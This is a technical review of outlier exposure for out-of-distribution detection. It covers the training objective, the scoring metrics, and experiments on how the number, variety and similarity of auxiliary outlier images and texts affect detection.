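# How the number, kind and semantic distance of auxiliary outliers affect outlier exposure

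## What outlier exposure trains a model to do, and how it is scored

Outlier exposure (OE) trains a machine-learning model to detect inputs that belong to none of the categories it was trained to recognise. The model trains on its ordinary labelled data and on a second set of images or texts, called auxiliary outliers, on which it learns to give low confidence. The aim is for its confidence to also be low on unfamiliar inputs that nobody collected in advance, so that a system can abstain on them or pass them to a person. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich named the method and gave it its usual form in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2019.

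Researchers call an input in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the classes and the data source that the model has to handle, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of the training classes. They score the trained model on unfamiliar examples called test outliers. These must differ from the auxiliary outliers, because otherwise a good score might only reflect memorization of the training set. Users of the method must decide which auxiliary outliers to collect, how many, and how similar they should be to the training classes.

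### Why a classifier needs an outlier score

A classifier with K classes turns an input into K numbers, called logits, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one. No class stands for "none of these", so a classifier of animals given a photograph of a bridge still divides all its probability among the animals. To abstain on such inputs, a system needs an outlier score and a threshold for declining to answer. The score that takes the least extra computation is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the classifier gives to the most likely class. A low MSP counts as a sign of an outlier.

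After ordinary training, the MSP is often high on outliers, where it should be low. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. Its mean MSP was 0.95 on new images of those ten classes, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, 0.76 on images of a hundred other classes of object, and 0.83 on smoothed random noise.

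Part of the explanation is geometric. Networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, divide the input space into finitely many regions and compute a linear function plus a constant on each. A ray outward from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there, and from that point every logit changes at a constant rate. Hein and colleagues proved that, in almost every direction, the gap between the largest logit and the rest then grows without limit, so the largest softmax probability tends to 1. The proof requires inputs that can grow without limit, but pixel values are bounded, so the proof alone does not account for the figures above.

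Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give a reason that does apply to ordinary images. Training a classifier to separate cars from trucks does not require it to learn the features that mark a dog, and if a dog shares the features that separate trucks from cars, the classifier will confidently label it a truck. They trained a network on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and then tested it on dogs. The network's internal representations of dogs overlapped with those of cats, and a standard distance-based detector was barely better than chance at separating the dogs from the training classes.

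### The training objective

OE changes the training signal. For a classifier f that assigns probability f_k(x) to class k, Hendrycks and colleagues minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{normal}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{auxiliary}}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log f_k(x')\Big].$$

The left-hand term is the usual cross-entropy on labelled data, which is small when the classifier gives the correct class high probability. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the classifier's output, which is smallest when the classifier spreads probability evenly over all K classes. The outlier weight λ sets how much the auxiliary outliers count. Hendrycks and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for images and λ = 1.0 for text. They chose these values early on, using noise and corrupted training images as stand-in outliers, so that classification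 accuracy would barely drop.

In most of their image experiments, they trained a network normally and then fine-tuned it with this objective for ten passes over the data. Training from scratch with outliers present usually worked better but took longer.

Outlier exposure also extends to models without classes. For a density estimator, which assigns each image a likelihood, it replaces the uniform-distribution term with a penalty that applies unless a normal image is more likely than an auxiliary one by a set margin. This penalty fixed a failure in which a density estimator trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

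### What the loss asks for at a single image

The objective has an exact solution at each point, and the solution explains much of how auxiliary sets behave. Take an image x at which all the normal data belongs to class y. Let r(x) be the density of auxiliary outliers at x divided by the density of normal data there. Divided by the normal density, the contribution of x to the loss is

$$-\Big(1+\frac{\lambda r}{K}\Big)\log f_y \;-\; \sum_{k\neq y}\frac{\lambda r}{K}\log f_k .$$

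This is a weighted sum of negative logarithms. Since the probabilities must add up to one, the sum is smallest when each probability is proportional to its weight. The weights total 1 + λr, so the optimal probability of the correct class is

$$f_y(x)=\frac{1+\lambda r/K}{1+\lambda r}.$$

With K = 10 and λ = 0.5, the target confidence is 1 for an image from a region without auxiliary outliers (r = 0). Where the two densities are equal (r = 1), the target is 1.05/1.5 = 0.70, and each of the other nine classes gets about 0.03. As r grows, the target approaches the uniform value, 0.1.

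*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives the general version, in which x may be ambiguous between classes. The optimal output is a weighted average of the true class probabilities, with weight 1/(1 + λr), and the uniform distribution. A low MSP can therefore arise in two ways. An image that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog has a target of 0.5 even if no auxiliary outlier resembles it. A clear picture of a cat has the same target only where auxiliary outliers are two and a half times as dense as normal data. Li and colleagues criticize confidence scores in general on the same grounds, arguing that uncertainty about which label is right differs from uncertainty about whether any label is right.

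The ratio r compares densities, so it does not depend on the number of auxiliary images. A larger set helps only by giving a better sample of the same distribution. If the auxiliary set contains pictures of the training classes, r rises above zero on normal images and the target confidence on those images drops.

Where there are neither normal data nor auxiliary outliers, r is zero divided by zero. The loss does not constrain the network's output there, so the output depends on how the network generalises. Most test outliers fall in such places, so Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend an auxiliary distribution that covers every possible input. Uniform random pixels formally do this, but they cover the space too thinly to be of much practical use. When Hein and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier to be unconfident on smoothed noise, its confidence on such noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10.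 Its confidence also fell from 0.80 to 0.33 on house numbers, which are unlike the noise, but stayed at 0.76 on the hundred other object classes, which are the most similar to the training data.

Li and colleagues used real photographs from 597 ImageNet classes as auxiliary outliers for CIFAR-10. Detection improved on most test sets, but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. One possible cause is that the model can lower its loss by using any feature that separates the two training collections, including differences in source or image processing. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes this criticism of auxiliary sets taken from a different dataset than the normal images.

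### How to read the scores

Papers on outlier exposure often report three measures. Suppose a detector scores nine images, with a higher score meaning more outlying. The five normal images get 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. The four outliers get 0.08, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, so the first scores close to the normal images.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random normal image, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50%. Here there are 5 × 4 = 20 pairs of one outlier and one normal image, and the outlier scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 85%.

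AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how rare outliers are. Precision is the share of flagged images that are outliers. In the ranking, the four outliers come first, second, third and seventh, so precision is 1 at each of the first three and 4/7 at the last, for an average of 89%. With ten times as many normal images at the same scores, the AUPR drops to 78% while the AUROC stays at 85%. Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one outlier for every five normal images, so random guessing would give an AUPR of about 17%.

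FPR95 is the false positive rate at a threshold that correctly classifies 95% of the positive class, but papers differ on which class is positive. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as positive, so their threshold must catch at least 95% of outliers. In the small example, that means catching all four, which requires a threshold of 0.08. This threshold also flags three of the five normal images, so FPR95 is 60%. Many later papers treat normal images as positive, so their threshold must accept at least 95% of normal images, which here means all five. It also accepts one of the four outliers, so FPR95 is 25% for the same detector and the same nine scores.

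Bitterwolf et al. and Li et al. follow the later convention, and so does *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang et al., 2026). FPR95 values from the original paper therefore should not go in the same table as theirs. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

### The recurring datasets and test settings

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of image collections.

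| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 classes of animal and vehicle; 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 × 32 pixels | Normal data; test outliers for CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 classes, none shared with CIFAR-10; same size and format | Normal data; test outliers for CIFAR-10 |
| SVHN | Photographed house numbers, 32 × 32 pixels | Normal data or test outliers |
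| ImageNet-30 | 30 classes from ImageNet, at higher resolution | Normal data, often one class at a time |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | Web images of 32 × 32 pixels | Auxiliary outliers for CIFAR and SVHN; withdrawn in 2020 |
| 300K Random Images | Filtered subset of 80 Million Tiny Images | Auxiliary outliers for CIFAR |
| ImageNet-22K | Images from about 22,000 classes | Auxiliary outliers for larger images |

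The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images, at MIT and New York University, took it offline in mid-2020 because it contained offensive images and used slurs as category names. They said the collection was too large, and its images too small, for people to inspect reliably (quoted in The Next Web, 2020). The early outlier exposure (OE) experiments used this collection. As a replacement, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) offer 300K Random Images in *Outlier Exposure*, the code repository for their paper. They removed images that had divisive metadata or belonged to the classes of CIFAR or of two scene datasets used as test outliers. This filter is stricter than the original one, which removed only images that appear in CIFAR itself. Bitterwolf and colleagues switched to OpenImages, another large photo collection, and OE still cut the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 53.0% to 15.2%.

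In the most common test setting, all the classes of a dataset are normal and the test outliers come from other datasets. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, divides these outlier datasets into near and far. Near sets differ from the normal data only in their classes, while far sets also differ obviously in style or domain. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at reduced size), and the far sets include SVHN, MNIST and photographs of textures.

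A one-vs-rest test treats one class as normal and uses all the other classes of the same dataset as test outliers. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this novelty detection. A leave-one-class-out test treats every class but one as normal and uses the remaining class as test outliers. In both tests, the normal images and the outliers come from the same dataset, so differences in cropping or compression don't help a detector tell them apart.

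With a single normal class, a softmax has no classes to divide probability between, so detectors instead learn to tell normal images from auxiliary ones directly. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the best such detector still depends on the density ratio r. It outputs 1/(1 + λr), where λ is now the weight on the auxiliary images.

### What the original experiments found

Against eight sets of test outliers, OE lowered the average FPR95 of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 34.9% to 9.5%, and that of a CIFAR-100 classifier from 62.7% to 38.5%. These figures treat outliers as the positive class. On text, exposure to Wikipedia sentences lowered a newsgroup classifier's false positive rate from 42.4% to 4.9%, at the looser requirement of catching 90% of outliers. Accuracy changed little. The CIFAR-10 error rate rose from 5.16% to 5.27% with fine-tuning, and fell to 4.26% when the network trained with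 outliers from the start.

The averages make OE look somewhat more effective than it is on photographs, because three of the eight test sets are synthetic noise or blobs. On the five photographic sets alone, the average FPR95 for CIFAR-100 fell from 70.0% to 53.3% with OE. When the test outliers were CIFAR-10 images, it hardly changed, from 64.9% to 62.1%.

Li and colleagues later found that OE reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by over 10% on images of the training classes whose appearance had changed, for instance through noise. They also report lower accuracy on ordinary test images, where Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no drop. The two groups used different networks and different auxiliary sets, which may explain the disagreement.

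Newer methods now treat plain OE as a baseline. In the comparison by Shen and colleagues, with normal images as the positive class, plain OE cuts the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 52.2% to 13.8%, and their own variant, which also uses auxiliary outliers, reaches 4.4%. On ImageNet-1K, which has a thousand classes of full-size photographs, the FPR95 is 61.9% with plain OE and 75.2% with the MSP of an ordinary classifier, while some methods that use no auxiliary outliers get below 50%. The case for OE is much stronger on small images, which most experiments on the choice of outliers have also used.

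### Three distances that are easy to confuse

Papers describe outliers as "near" or "far" without always making clear what they are near to. Three pairs of collections are involved:

- the auxiliary outliers and the training classes;
- the auxiliary outliers and the test outliers;
- the test outliers and the training classes.

The person assembling the auxiliary set controls only its distance from the training classes. The task determines the distance between test outliers and training classes, which *OpenOOD* describes as near or far. The distance between auxiliary and test outliers is usually unknown in deployment, because nobody can list in advance the inputs the model will receive.

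OE can work when all three are large. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a classifier of house numbers to general web photographs, and its FPR95 on icons and emojis fell from 11.4% to 0.3%. OE can fail when the test outliers are close to the training classes. When they exposed a classifier of 365 kinds of scene to ImageNet-22K and tested it on 69 other kinds of scene, its FPR95 was 87.3% before exposure and 87.5% after.

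If semantic distance behaves even roughly like ordinary distance, auxiliary outliers and test outliers that are both close to the training classes cannot be very far from each other. So when near auxiliary outliers help a model detect near test outliers, it may be because they sharpened the boundary around the training classes, or only because they resembled the test outliers.

In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus an "outlier" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. They tested it on the other CIFAR-100 classes and measured similarity by comparing class names in a language model's embedding space. The network recognised bottles and cans, which resemble the outliers it had trained on, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to keyboards and porcupines. The result is more an illustration than a measurement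 of OE, because the experiment used an explicit outlier class instead of OE's uniform target and had only two auxiliary classes.

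## How many outlier images a detector trained from scratch needs

Hendrycks and colleagues, the first to use outlier exposure, fine-tuned their classifiers so briefly that they often used only around 1% of the 80 Million Tiny Images, or about 800,000 images. They also tried a pool of 50,000, the size of the CIFAR training set, and found "a negligible degradation in detection performance", though they published no scores for it. They reported nothing for smaller pools, so 50,000 is an upper limit on the number needed, which could be much lower.

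The training loss doesn't set a minimum number of outlier images either, because a larger set only samples the same distribution more finely. The smallest number that works has to be found by experiment. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) started with a single outlier image and increased the number in powers of two up to the full collection.

### How the size sweep worked

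Most of the sweep consists of one-vs-rest tests. For each CIFAR-10 class, Liznerski and colleagues trained a network from random weights on the class's 5,000 images and the chosen number of outliers. They averaged the AUROC over classes and random seeds. They did the same on ImageNet-30 and on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. The outliers came from Tiny Images for CIFAR-10 and from ImageNet-22K for the other two datasets.

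On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30, every training batch held 128 normal images and 128 outliers, however few distinct outliers there were. When there was only one, it filled half of every batch. Over the 200 passes of CIFAR-10 training, the network processed that image about a million times, varied by random cropping, flipping, colour changes and pixel noise. The fixed batch split keeps the weight on outliers constant, so the curves show the effect of having fewer distinct outliers rather than of giving outliers less weight.

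By the same arithmetic, no CIFAR-10 run came close to using up the "full" collection, since a million draws cover little more than 1% of the tiny images. On CUB, which has only 30 training images per species, each batch held 30 normal images and 30 outliers, and each network was trained on at most 4,500 outliers in total.

### A binary classifier and a hypersphere classifier

The sweep compares two detectors. One is an ordinary binary classifier, whose final linear layer and sigmoid function output the probability that an image is normal. The other is the hypersphere classifier (HSC), a one-class method trained to map normal images close to a central point and outliers far from it.

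Both minimise cross-entropy, and they differ only in how the network's output vector φ(x) becomes a probability. HSC takes the probability that x is normal to be exp(−‖φ(x)‖²), which is 1 at the origin and falls towards 0 with distance. With y = 1 for a normal image and y = 0 for an outlier, the loss over N images is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\,y_i\,\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert^2-(1-y_i)\log\big(1-e^{-\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}\big)\Big].$$

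A normal image at a squared distance of 0.1 from the origin adds 0.1 to the sum, while an outlier at the same distance adds 2.35. At a squared distance of 3, the normal image adds 3 and the outlier adds only 0.05. At test time, the squared distance is the outlier score. Liznerski and colleagues got their best results after replacing the squared distance in the loss with √(‖φ(x)‖² + 1) − 1, which grows more slowly for distant points.

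HSC should cope better with few outliers, judging by the geometry. A binary classifier divides the space of output vectors with a flat boundary and counts everything on one side as normal, even if it lies far from every normal training image. HSC accepts only a ball around the origin, so an unfamiliar image counts as an outlier if the network maps it far out in any direction. HSC also has something to learn without outliers, because its loss becomes the average squared distance to the origin, which is the objective of an older one-class method called Deep SVDD. A binary classifier trained without outliers can reach zero loss by calling everything normal.

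This advantage should disappear with plenty of outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues' formula for the ideal detector's output, 1/(1 + λr), applies to any detector that minimises this cross-entropy, and λ is 1 because the batches are balanced. HSC reaches this ideal when the squared distance equals log(1 + r), and the binary classifier reaches it when its sigmoid outputs 1/(1 + r), so the two ideal detectors rank images identically. They can differ only on images whose scores the training data doesn't determine, and there are many such images when the outlier set is small.

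### How quickly the binary classifier caught up

HSC did better than the binary classifier with very few outliers, but the binary classifier overtook it at 8 outliers on CIFAR-10 and at about 32 on ImageNet-30 and CUB. With about 256 random outliers, the binary classifier also beat CSI's AUROC of 91.6% on ImageNet-30, the previous best result. CSI is a more elaborate method that trains only on normal images.

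With the full sets the two detectors were almost level. Liznerski and colleagues report these AUROC values for one-vs-rest tests:

| Normal data | Auxiliary outliers | HSC | Binary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet-30 | ImageNet-22K | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| CUB (bird species) | ImageNet-22K | 83.2% | 84.1% |
| DTD (textures) | ImageNet-22K | 72.7% | 73.3% |
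| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-100 in greyscale | 87.3% | 86.4% |
| MNIST (digits) | EMNIST (mostly handwritten letters) | 98.2% | 98.4% |

At the crossing points of 8 and 32 outliers, one method passes another, but neither is good yet. Thirty-two random outliers gave HSC an AUROC in the high seventies, roughly what it reached with one ideally chosen outlier. Even 256 outliers were only enough to pass a record achieved without outliers. The full ImageNet-22K set added up to six more points, which is most of the 8.4-point gap between 91.6% and a perfect score.

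Part of the benefit of a larger outlier set in the CIFAR-10 curve may come from images that resemble the test outliers. The researchers removed the CIFAR images themselves from the tiny images, but a web collection of that size has many other photographs of dogs, ships and trucks. A large random sample will probably include some that look like the test outliers, while a sample of eight probably won't. ImageNet-30 is less affected, because its outlier set excluded all the images of ImageNet-1K, the collection from which its 30 classes come.

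### When the normal data has many classes or little detail

In a one-vs-rest test, the normal images all belong to one class, so a detector can do well by learning what that class looks like. The leave-one-class-out test is harder because the normal data covers nine classes on CIFAR-10 and 29 on ImageNet-30. Liznerski and colleagues found that both detectors needed more outliers to perform well on this test, but they don't give a threshold.

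Even with the full outlier sets, both detectors scored below their one-vs-rest results. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC was 84.8% for HSC and 86.6% for the binary classifier, about ten points lower. On ImageNet-30, it was about 88% for both. Scores also varied widely between classes. On CIFAR-10, the binary classifier scored 92.0% when ships were the unfamiliar class but only 77.0% for deer, which look much more like the other animals in the normal data.

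The two kinds of test are hard to compare directly because their training differed. To save computing time, the leave-one-class-out sweep used 30 training passes instead of 150 or 200, with no augmentation on CIFAR-10 and only random cropping on ImageNet-30. Shorter training with less varied images could itself make a small outlier set less effective. It still makes sense that leave-one-class-out detectors need more outliers, because a boundary around nine or 29 kinds of object can be wrong in more places.

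On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, HSC performed about as well with one outlier as with thousands, while the binary classifier needed a large set to become competitive. Outliers could hardly help HSC because these small greyscale images vary little, and Deep SVDD already reaches 86.3% on Fashion-MNIST without any outliers. The geometric argument for one-class methods therefore holds on simple images, although it fails on photographs once training includes a few dozen outliers.

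### When more photographs hardly help

On some tasks the curves are nearly flat because photographs are the wrong kind of outlier. Liznerski and colleagues tested this on two datasets, using ImageNet-22K pictures as the outliers. DTD has 47 classes of texture, such as "cracked" and "braided". MVTec-AD has factory photographs of objects and materials such as screws, bottles and carpet, and the detector must find the defective ones after training only on intact ones.

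On textures, HSC scored 72.7% with the full outlier set, against 56.8% for Deep SVDD without outliers. The photographs therefore helped somewhat, but their number had little effect. The number mattered even less on MVTec-AD. With the full set, HSC scored about 70% and the binary classifier 66%, compared with 64% for Deep SVDD and about 99% for a specialised method. A scratched screw looks almost the same as an intact one, and a network can't learn about scratches from pictures of cats and trucks.

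Results for individual MVTec-AD objects vary widely around the average. On floor tiles, photographs raised the AUROC from 63.7% with Deep SVDD to 95.3% with HSC. On screws, HSC with photographs scored 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. These figures are rough, because they rest on only two training runs per object, and for some objects the runs differ by ten points or more. Still, if a few hundred photographs have not helped on a similar inspection task, a few million more are unlikely to, and it is better to try outliers of another kind.

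### What a single outlier image can do

A random sample averages over good and bad pictures. To see how much individual pictures differ, Liznerski and colleagues looked for the one outlier that produced the best detector for each class, and the one that produced the worst. Judging a single candidate means training a whole network, so they could not try every picture and used an evolutionary search instead:

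1. The search starts with 64 random pictures from the outlier collection. For each, it trains a new network on all the normal images with that picture as the only outlier. The picture's fitness is the network's AUROC on the test set, averaged over two random seeds.
2. For the next generation, it fills each of the 64 places with the fittest of three randomly drawn members.
3. With a probability of 55%, it then swaps a member for a similar picture. It draws 10,000 random pictures, keeps the 50 whose pixels are closest to the member's, and picks one of them. With a probability of 5%, it replaces a pair of members with pictures that are close to both.
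4. It trains and scores networks for the new generation, and repeats the cycle 50 times.

Searching for the worst outlier works the same way, except that the least fit of the three survives. With this procedure, a search for one class takes about 6,500 training runs, so the researchers cut each run to 30 passes and used little or no augmentation. For the larger images, they searched only the first ten classes of ImageNet-30, a subset they call ImageNet-10, but still tested against all 30.

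| Normal data | HSC, best outlier | HSC, worst outlier | Binary, best outlier | Binary, worst outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 43.3% | 69.9% | 31.6% |
| ImageNet-10 | 79.3% | 39.2% | 75.5% | 26.3% |

With only one outlier image in the training set, detectors ranged from accurate to far worse than random guessing, which gives an AUROC of 50%. For airliners, the best outlier gave HSC an AUROC of 91.1%. For dragonflies, the worst outlier gave the binary classifier 13.6%, so it ranked a dragonfly as more outlying than an image of something else about 86% of the time.

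Colour is a likely explanation, because pictures with colour patterns like those of the normal class turned up more often among the worst outliers. If the normal class is ships and the only outlier is a picture with a lot of blue in it, the network can learn to treat some shade or arrangement of blue as the sign of an outlier. New ship photographs, with their sea and sky, then show more of that blue than photographs of frogs or horses do, so the network scores ships as more anomalous. The best outliers for ships were all brownish outdoor photographs with HSC, but with the binary classifier they had no obvious theme and ranged from greenery to stylised lettering.

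A follow-up experiment supports the idea that HSC relies on colour and overall layout. Liznerski and colleagues repeated the search on blurred images, which keep colours but lose fine detail. The best single outlier for CIFAR-10 still gave HSC 77.5%. When they instead removed the coarse information and kept only edges, HSC's best result fell to 68.8%.

The finding about colour seems to contradict earlier work in which outliers close to the normal data were the most useful. Liznerski and colleagues suggest that this conclusion may not hold when outliers are scarce. A network trained with one outlier can learn which differences matter only from that image, whereas in a large set other images would offset a misleading one.

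The search chose each image by its score on the test outliers, which nobody has in advance, so these figures estimate the best and worst that one image can do rather than what a user would get from one. The search can miss better images. Pure random search, which the researchers ran as a check, did slightly worse on CIFAR-10 but found better images for the binary classifier on ImageNet-10, at 77.8% against 75.5%. The best scores are also biased upward, because keeping the highest of thousands of scores, each from only two runs, partly selects for luck.

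For a user with few outliers, the gap between the scores with the best and worst outlier images matters more than the best score, because whether the detector works at all can depend on which images are used. The gap is 34 points for HSC on CIFAR-10 and 49 points for the binary classifier on ImageNet-10. HSC did better than the binary classifier with both its best and its worst image, so it is the safer choice below about 32 outliers.

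### Smaller pools for classifiers with many classes

All the detectors in the sweep ignore class labels, even in the leave-one-class-out test. A classifier trained with the usual form of outlier exposure uses the labels and must still predict them accurately, so the thresholds of 8, 32 and 256 do not carry over to it directly.

*Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) compares four methods of fine-tuning CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks with pools of 50,000, 40,000 and 30,000 outliers. Besides plain OE and the paper's own method, DivOE, it tests two methods that select outliers from the pool during training. NTOM favors the hardest outliers, and POEM samples those near the estimated boundary. The paper reports a lower FPR95 for DivOE than for NTOM and POEM as the pool shrinks.

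The experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of outliers, because Zhu and colleagues did not draw the smaller pools at random. They kept the outliers that were easiest to tell from normal images, to imitate a user who has failed to collect any difficult ones. Each cut therefore removed the most difficult of the remaining outliers, and a higher error at 30,000 could come from the lower number or from the missing hard cases. At this scale, the composition of a pool evidently matters even when its size is fixed. In a related test, they held the number at 50,000 and changed only 10,000 of the images, and the error was lowest when those 10,000 included the most informative outliers.

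DivOE is a way to get more out of a limited pool of outliers. In each batch, it alters the pixels of half the outliers in five small steps, each chosen to make the network more confident that the image belongs to a known class. It then trains the network to be unconfident on both the altered images and the untouched half. With the full pool and normal images as the positive class, DivOE lowered FPR95 from 13.8% to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.7% to 24.8% on CIFAR-100.

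Altering every outlier raised the error to 22.1% on CIFAR-10 and 43.2% on CIFAR-100, much worse than plain OE. Altered copies can supplement real outliers but not replace them, and the gain is modest compared with the gain from the first real outliers.

### Numbers for text

The newest evidence on small auxiliary sets comes from text. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) take a language model that summarises BBC news articles and, without changing it, train a small detector on its internal representations of each word or word fragment. Because the language model has already learned a lot about text, their numbers are not comparable with those for image networks trained from random weights.

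The detector computes a distance d between a text and the normal training texts, weighting tokens by learned attention. When auxiliary outliers are available, it takes exp(−d²) as the probability that the text is normal and minimises cross-entropy, as HSC does with a different distance. Hofmann and colleagues used 100,000 normal texts and 0 to 10,000 auxiliary texts from C4, a large collection of web pages.

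Detection improved with more auxiliary texts, but it was already good without any. The average FPR95 over four test collections fell from 4.67% with no auxiliary texts to 0.11% with 10,000. Most of the improvement came from test texts that resemble BBC news. For CNN and Daily Mail articles, FPR95 fell from 12.9% to 0.05%. Reddit posts and casual chat dialogues were easy to detect from the start, and AP-OOD and two of the three methods it was compared with were nearly perfect on them with as few as 8 auxiliary texts.

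The researchers used held-out C4 texts to choose the detector's settings even in the zero-outlier case, where it trained on normal texts alone. A user with no auxiliary texts would have to choose those settings some other way and might do worse.

In translation, the results varied much more between kinds of text. Hofmann and colleagues trained an English-to-French model with and without 100,000 auxiliary sentences from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated web pages. Adding the sentences lowered the average FPR95 from 75.3% to 49.4%. On passages from the Koran it fell from 91.1% to 11.6%, but it rose from 89.2% to 95.9% on legal texts and from 61.6% to 79.8% on medical texts. The 100,000 outliers were evidently enough to move the boundary a long way, but they moved it in the wrong direction for legal and medical texts. Hofmann and colleagues warn that the boundary may not suit the task if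 the auxiliary texts differ from the outliers that appear when the system is used.

The table lists the numbers from these experiments. Some are the point at which a method becomes competitive, and others are the point at which more outliers stop helping.

| Setting | Number of auxiliary outliers needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, brief fine-tuning with tiny images | 50,000 do almost as well as the usual 800,000 or so | Hendrycks and colleagues |
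| One normal class, CIFAR-10 | 8 for a binary classifier to overtake HSC | Liznerski and colleagues |
| One normal class, ImageNet-30 or CUB | About 32 for a binary classifier to overtake HSC | Liznerski and colleagues |
| One normal class, ImageNet-30 | About 256 to beat the best earlier method (91.6%) | Liznerski and colleagues |
| Many normal classes without labels (leave-one-class-out) | More than with one normal class; no threshold reported | Liznerski and colleagues |
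| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 1 for HSC; a large set for a binary classifier | Liznerski and colleagues |
| Textures and factory defects, with photographs as outliers | Number makes little difference | Liznerski and colleagues |
| CIFAR classifier, easiest outliers only | Tested at 30,000 to 50,000; no threshold reported | Zhu and colleagues |
| News summariser, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as test outliers | 8 for near-perfect detection | Hofmann and colleagues |
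| News summariser, other news sites as test outliers | 10,000 (the most tested) bring FPR95 below 0.5% | Hofmann and colleagues |

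## Whether more images or more kinds of images help

A larger auxiliary set usually shows more kinds of object, so the gains Liznerski and colleagues found as they enlarged the set could come from the number of images, the number of kinds, or both. Someone with a limited budget has to choose between collecting more images of the same kinds and looking for images of new ones.

### Adding outlier classes to a ten-class problem

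Hendrycks and colleagues studied variety by exposing a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. They report the average AUPR:

| Auxiliary outliers | Images available | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.2% |
| 10 CIFAR-100 classes | 5,000 | 78.5% |
| 30 CIFAR-100 classes | 15,000 | 85.1% |
| 50 CIFAR-100 classes | 25,000 | 85.3% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | About 800,000 used | 90.5% |

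The image counts for CIFAR-100 assume that Hendrycks and colleagues used all 500 training images of each class. Ten classes gave more than half the improvement that the tiny images gave. The next 20 classes added 6.6 points, the 20 after that added only 0.2, and classes beyond the fiftieth barely helped. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that diversity matters as well as size.

The class counts alone can't establish this, because each extra class also added images, so going from 10 to 30 classes tripled both. A fairer comparison is between CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images and their pool of 50,000 tiny images. CIFAR-100's AUPR levelled off near 85%. The tiny-image pool did almost as well as the usual one, so its AUPR was probably near 90%, which would make the broader source about five points better. The real gap may be larger, since CIFAR-100 is also one of the usual test sets for CIFAR-10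 and they don't say whether they left it out of this average.

When Hendrycks and colleagues used 50,000 CIFAR-10 images as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, detection hardly improved over ordinary training. Ten outlier classes had greatly helped a classifier with ten normal classes, but they did little for one with a hundred. The amount of variety needed probably depends on how varied the normal data is.

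Two broad sources of outliers can work about equally well. When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced Wikipedia sentences with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, as the outliers for a film-review classifier, the AUROC rose from 89.3% to 90.1%.

### Why a single outlier class can be enough

In the one-vs-rest experiments of Liznerski and colleagues, outliers from a single CIFAR-100 class were enough to train a good detector. For example, they trained an automobile detector against images of beavers. This task is much easier than the one in the 2019 experiment, so the result may not mean that variety is unimportant.

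Six of the nine test outlier classes for automobiles are animals, and three are vehicles. Suppose a network trained with beaver images as outliers learns only to tell animals from automobiles. If it ranks every animal as more outlying than every automobile, and does no better than chance on airplanes, ships and trucks, its AUROC is (6 × 100% + 3 × 50%)/9, or 83%. Anything it also learns about what automobiles look like raises the score further.

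The same beavers are much less useful to a classifier of all ten CIFAR-10 classes. Six of those classes are animals, so looking like an animal is no longer a sign of an outlier. The network has to learn the details that separate beavers from cats, dogs and deer while also keeping its ten classes apart, and those details are unlikely to help it reject house numbers or textures. A narrow set of outliers can therefore be enough for one compact normal class, but not for a mixed one, which needs outliers that differ from it in many ways.

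### Holding the number of images fixed

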